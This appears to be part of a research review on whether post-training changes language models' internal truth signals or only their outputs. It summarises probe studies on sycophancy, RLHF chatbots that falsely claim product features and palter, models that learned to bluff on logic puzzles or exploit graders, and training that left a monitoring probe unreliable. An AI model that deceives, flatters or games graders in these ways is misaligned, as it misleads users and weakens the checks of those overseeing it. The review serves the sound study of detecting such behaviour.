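Any further training can shift a network's activations, so a developer also needs to know how much unrelated training would shift them. Pandey trained two small models with DPO to reduce sycophancy and trained matching copies on neutral preference pairs as a placebo. The anti-sycophancy training reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey also measured how well probes transferred between sycophancy and false statements. The AUROC for this transfer changed by less than 0.026 after the anti-sycophancy training and less than 0.002 after the placebo.

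Pandey decided in advance to treat changes of up to 0.05 as no change. This is better practice than reporting that no significant difference was found, which might only mean that the experiment was too small. The result is good evidence that a signal distinguishing right from wrong survived this training. It can't show the signal's function, because the test didn't use statements that raters get wrong. The training was also light, with 1,000 pairs and small add-on weight matrices, so heavier reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

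### Results that would separate the two

A decisive experiment would start with a signal that has been shown to affect whether the model endorses a statement. The researcher would then measure that signal on statements that raters get wrong but the model has the information to get right. The invented figures below show two ways an intervention could raise truthful answers from 30% to 90%.

| Measured on statements that raters get wrong | Changed representation | Changed output alone |
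|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 30% → 90% | 30% → 90% |
| Signal's AUROC for truth | 0.10 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Signal's AUROC for what raters believe | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

To show that training changed a representation, a researcher must find a signal that follows the raters' beliefs before training and the truth afterwards. Steering the signal must change what the model endorses both before and after training, and placebo training must leave the signal following the raters' beliefs. It isn't enough that a probe fitted before training and kept fixed fails afterwards, because the network may have moved the same signal to a new direction. The researcher would have to locate the signal again by its effect on the model's answers and check what it follows after training. Refitting the probe and finding the truth elsewhere in the network isn't enough either, since the model may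 not use what that probe reads.

If training changed only the output, the signal follows the truth both before and after training. Before training, some later step overrides the signal, and the model gives the answer that raters expect. After training, that step no longer overrides it. Copying the later step's old activations into the trained network should then bring back the false answers, even though the truth signal stays the same.

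## Measurements inside models before and after training

Existing experiments cover only parts of the decisive test described above. Some compare a base model with its post-trained version, so any stage of post-training could have caused any difference they find. Others apply a single intervention and measure the activations before and after it.

### Plain facts after ordinary post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with only SFT, and the finished Instruct model. Each version labelled simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", as true or false. The researchers then calculated

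truth direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

They calculated this direction on five datasets and used it to classify the statements in a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. A probe built on the Instruct model classified that model's activations with an average accuracy of 92.7%, and a probe built on the base model classified the same activations with 93.2% accuracy without any changes. The base model's probe therefore still worked for plain facts after post-training.

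The base model's direction also still affected the Instruct model's answers. The researchers added or subtracted a direction to push the model towards the opposite answer, and measured the effect on a scale where 1 means complete certainty in that answer. The average effect was 0.78 with the base model's direction and 0.76 with the Instruct model's own. Results on Mistral-7B were similar.

A comparison with refusal suggests that this method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues used the same method to calculate a direction for refusing harmful requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. The fact that the two models share most of their weights therefore isn't enough to explain why their truth directions match.

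The post-trained models seem to have kept the base model's representations of facts and developed new ones that the base model can't use. The researchers copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, to see whether the model would then answer "true". Activations from the base model almost always had this effect in the post-trained models, but copying in the opposite direction often failed.

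These statements were all uncontroversial, so the tests can't separate a signal for truth from one for raters' beliefs. No user offered an opinion on them either.

### Claims and beliefs after RLHF

A model may have an incentive to misstate a fact in its own prompt. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in the shopping chatbots from their work on hindsight ratings, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. A customer wants a particular feature, and the chatbot's private product information shows that the cheapest item has it, shows that the item lacks it, or shows neither. The table shows how often the Llama-3-8B chatbot claimed that the item had the feature.

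| Product information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the information and the claim fell from 0.575 to 0.269, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot still made the claim less often when it was false.

The researchers also asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each item and took the probability of its answer as its belief. From this they calculated a "Bullshit Index":

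index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

A model that always says what it believes scores near 0 on the index, and so does one that consistently lies, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what was true.

The index can also rise when a model simply becomes more willing to say yes. A chatbot that says yes on weaker grounds misleads customers, but it isn't indifferent to the truth. If the gap between the average beliefs behind "yes" and other claims stays the same, the correlation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of claims that are "yes". In the table, q rises from 40% to 83%, which would lower the correlation by about a quarter. The exact effect is unknown because the researchers calculated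 the index on a different set of scenarios.

These beliefs are also outputs, so RLHF could have changed them along with the claims. The experiment gives good evidence that the claims diverged from the beliefs, but it didn't measure activations.

A probe for false statements would miss paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios. It also became more harmful, lowering the customer's utility by 0.89 in a regression, compared with 0.49 before RLHF.

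### Sycophantic answers and other falsehoods

Ying and colleagues found that their truth probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic answers in a chat model. To see whether post-training was responsible, they compared chat models with their base versions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting sycophantic answers with probes fitted to four kinds of true and false statements.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
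|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. This is consistent with what Du and colleagues found in the same 8-billion-parameter pair, because the direction for plain facts can stay the same while the activations on sycophantic answers stop lining up with it.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is still thin. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only with stronger regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small. The researchers also didn't test whether reversing the separation would reduce sycophancy.

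Part of the drop could also come from a change in which answers the models abandon. The 70-billion-parameter chat model changed its answer to match the user's on only 8.5% of questions, and it was more likely to do so when it was unsure. A truth probe has less to detect when the model has only weak information about the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only answers that the model initially gave a probability above 50%, but this still groups answers it was 55% sure of with answers it was 99% sure of.

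### A direct test of anti-sycophancy training

Pandey's placebo-controlled experiment builds on the overlap between the attention heads that respond most to a user's mistakes and those that respond most to false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across 12 models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

Besides switching off the shared heads, Pandey tried removing a "sycophancy direction" from the activations, calculated as the average activations when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right. Removing it made models agree more, because the direction carries information that the user is wrong. In Gemma-2-27B, agreement with wrong users rose from 10.5% to 100%.

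The anti-sycophancy training cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The user was right in half of the preference pairs, so a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. The placebo training used the same prompts and pool of replies but chose the preferred reply at random. The sycophancy rates are rough because the test had only 50 questions, each with one user who was right and one who was wrong.

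Pandey fitted probes to distinguish wrong users from right ones, then tested the probes on plain true and false statements to see whether the activations had changed. The table gives the AUROC on those statements.

| Model | Before training | After anti-sycophancy training | After placebo training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The Mistral result is convincing because the model's sycophancy almost vanished while the probe worked as well as before. Gemma's result is weaker because its probe was only 0.174 better than guessing before training. Training removed 0.026 of that, or 15%, and Pandey's margin of 0.05 would have allowed a loss of 29%. A probe of the same kind had reached 0.83 on a later layer and would have been a better test.

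Pandey also points out that the confidence intervals for the three conditions overlap, but this adds little because intervals can overlap even when the true difference is larger than the margin. Pandey does not report applying the original probe, without refitting, after training. Probes fitted after training could have given the same scores even if training had moved the whole signal to a new direction.

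### What changed in the use of the signal

Pandey also measured how much each task depends on the other's direction. The results suggest that something inside these models did change.

Before the anti-sycophancy training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral made its responses to true and false statements differ 11% more. After training, removing it made them differ 18% less. Removing the direction for false statements lowered sycophancy by 14% before training and by 22% after it. Probes could still find the same information after training, but the network used it differently.

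The effects in Gemma after training were larger, at 54% and 42%, but Pandey didn't run a matching analysis before training. This measurement also lacks a placebo result, so any fine-tuning of the same size might have had a similar effect.

A comparison between two releases of Llama suggests the same conclusion. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base model but post-trained them differently.

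| Measurement | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy with the direction removed | 49.5% | 30.5% |
| Heads shared by both tasks, out of the top 72 | 57 | 51 |

Pandey concludes that the new post-training masked the circuit for sycophancy without removing it. A more favourable interpretation is also possible, that the newer model makes more use of the information that a user is wrong. Llama 3.3 is 35.5 points less sycophantic than its predecessor with that direction in place, but only 19 points less without it, so nearly half of the improvement depends on the direction. Because Meta's update changed post-training as a whole, the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

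Pandey also compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr, a version trained further with DPO, and found that sycophancy had risen 3.6-fold while the correlation between the two rankings of heads barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. The overlap between heads stayed roughly the same whether sycophancy rose or fell, so it can't explain either change.

### Why the probe studies disagree

Pandey found that a probe fitted to sycophancy prompts could detect false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ying and colleagues found poor transfer between truth and sycophancy in chat models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited overlap between sycophancy and truth directions.

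In an appendix, Pandey attributes the difference to the type of probe. According to Pandey, an ordinary probe picks up task-specific details along with the signal the tasks share, so probes for two tasks can point in almost perpendicular directions, while subtracting one average activation from another keeps only the shared signal. Pandey credits this subtraction method with the AUROC of 0.83, but describes the probe in the appendix on its design as a logistic regression on the full activations. Ying and colleagues also used logistic regression, so the type of probe can't account for the difference.

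The studies also gave the probes different things to distinguish, which is a more likely explanation.

| Study | Cases labelled sycophantic | Cases used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey | The user is wrong, whatever the model then answers | The user is right |
| Ying and colleagues | The model drops its own answer for the user's | The user suggests the model's own answer |
| Genadi and colleagues | The model drops a right answer after the user doubts it | The model keeps a right answer after the same doubt |

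Gemma-2-2B agreed with 28% of wrong users in Pandey's main test, so it disagreed with the user on most of the prompts labelled sycophantic. Ying and colleagues included only cases where the model gave in. Both results make sense if the signal for an error is strong when a model resists and weak when it gives in. Genadi and colleagues kept the user's objection the same in both groups, so their probe may detect deference rather than error.

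Pandey's main conclusion is that models register the user's error and agree anyway. However, the signal might be present on average across prompts where the user is wrong but too weak in the ones where the model agrees. Scoring the probe separately on those prompts would settle the question.

Another of Pandey's measurements hints that the two groups differ. Pandey estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer and compared trials where it gave in with trials where it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups was largest before the final layer and then shrank. Pandey takes this as a sign that later layers override a correct judgement. But if the model had detected the error equally well in both groups, the gap should have started small and grown as the override took effect. The large earlier gap suggests that the trials had already diverged. In Llama-3.1-70B,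 the gap was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a separate override in the middle.

### After a model learned to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov applied a frozen probe to ten models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. These models answered "derivable" on at least 80% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow from the rules.

The probe still almost always ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But with its original cutoff, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the models' false answers.

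An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose the probe labels any puzzle scoring above 0 as derivable. Before training, underivable puzzles score about −2 and derivable ones about +2. After training, the scores are +1 and +3. Derivable puzzles still score higher, but the probe now labels every puzzle as derivable.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth but stopped reporting it. The scores kept their order, which supports this conclusion. Their shift is harder to interpret because the probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to give, as the first probe in Jayabahu's game did. That would explain why the scores moved towards "derivable". The two groups would still stay apart if the probe also detected the truth.

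In the runs that ended with honest models, the probe classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly with its original cutoff. Some of those models had bluffed heavily earlier in training and then recovered. Their recovery is easier to understand if they distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally throughout training.

Other studies that Bottman and Oblomkov cite suggest that models often retain information even after training makes them worse at expressing it. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that SFT made models worse at saying "I don't know", but a probe fitted to the base model still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models with RLVR on programming tasks and refitted their probes afterwards. A probe for the task's domain still separated honest code from code that exploited the grader, although probes for deception in general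 did much worse.

Training can also preserve the information but change the direction that encodes it. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Nabi (2026) found that a probe refitted after GRPO was as accurate as before, but its direction had rotated. In the bluffing models, by contrast, the old direction remained usable.

### Training aimed at the activations

Developers can also intervene on the activations during training. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) added a sycophancy signal while the model was learning from sycophantic replies. Because the signal already pushes the model towards such replies, the model's weights should need to change less. The researchers then tested the model without the signal.

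To find the signal, they had each model write a sycophantic and an independent reply to the same requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and chose the feature whose activity differed most between the two kinds of reply. They tested three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

In the largest model, the method reduced sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies, a relative cut of 62%. Those two figures imply rates of about 86% with ordinary fine-tuning and 33% with the method. Subtracting a modest amount of the feature during training made the models more sycophantic.

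Adding random features sometimes worked as well as adding the chosen feature at high strengths, especially in the largest model. At low strengths, the chosen feature gave clearer control than random ones in all three models. The method therefore seems to depend partly on using the right feature, but a large reduction in sycophancy alone doesn't prove that it does.

The experiment shows how to limit the sycophancy a model learns from bad examples, but not how to restore truthful reporting in a model that has already lost it. Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy as excessive flattery or validation, and their main evidence is behavioural. They say the result doesn't establish that the weights learned an exact opposite of the added signal.

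Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, intervene on how much a decision depends on a concept. A reward model, for example, may need to detect that a reply agrees with the user, but it shouldn't prefer the reply for that reason. They add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (effect of the concept on the decision)²

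If strengthening the "agrees with the user" signal by a fixed amount raises a model's preference for a reply by 0.6, the penalty is 0.36λ. The penalty is zero if strengthening the signal has no effect on the preference, even when the network clearly represents agreement.

This method reduced sycophancy when applied during DPO to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the preference data or reducing general capabilities. The sycophancy came from the overall pattern of the data rather than any single example, and methods that altered only the data or the loss had failed to prevent it. A linear probe refitted after training could still detect sycophancy. This is good evidence that training can reduce a model's reliance on a concept while leaving the concept detectable. But the result concerns sycophancy, so it doesn't establish what happened to the model's signal for truth.

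Training against a probe can also make the probe unreliable. Fel and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and penalised outputs that a probe flagged. When they let training adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, reward hacking stopped, but the original probe became much less reliable. Refitting the probe made it work again. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training could change only which outputs the model produced.

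A probe can stop detecting a concept because the concept has moved to another direction, disappeared from the layer, or become nonlinearly encoded. A refitted linear probe can find a concept that has moved but may miss one that is encoded nonlinearly, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

### Internal evidence for each kind of intervention

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of intervention, and most of it comes from small models.

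| Intervention | Internal evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data that makes the user's opinion uninformative | Probe transfer and ablations by Pandey; distances between activations by Irpan and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3 4B |
| Rewards from checked answers | Frozen probe by Bottman and Oblomkov | A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Better judgments from experts, debate or hindsight | No comparison of activations | None |
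| Penalties for misleading persuasion | No before-and-after test of a truth signal; related work on sycophancy by Fel and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters in the related work |

The most useful next experiment on balanced data would use misconceptions that raters share but the model can correct when asked neutrally. Pandey's findings may also not extend to matters of opinion. When models agreed with users on questions without a correct answer, many of the same heads were active, but those heads wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

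For checked rewards, the frozen probe needs testing on factual questions in which a user pushes a wrong answer. The logic puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, and the pressure to answer falsely came from the reward. Models trained to abstain or state their confidence need to be tested for whether their activations differ between facts they know and facts they would have to guess.

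Measurements inside models are most lacking for debate and hindsight ratings, but it may take little work to start filling this gap. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate and on hindsight ratings began from the same models. Researchers could fit a probe to the starting model to detect product features stated in the prompt, then apply it unchanged to both chatbots. If the probe worked equally well on both, they could test whether the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings uses this information more when it answers a customer.

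In the courtroom experiment on persuasion penalties, each case comes with a complete list of evidence, which provides the labels for a probe. The trained prosecutor models had become worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked. A probe could test whether their activations still distinguished real from invented evidence, and whether the penalty changed that. The lie-detector studies used probes to label training data, so a before-and-after test would need a separate probe.
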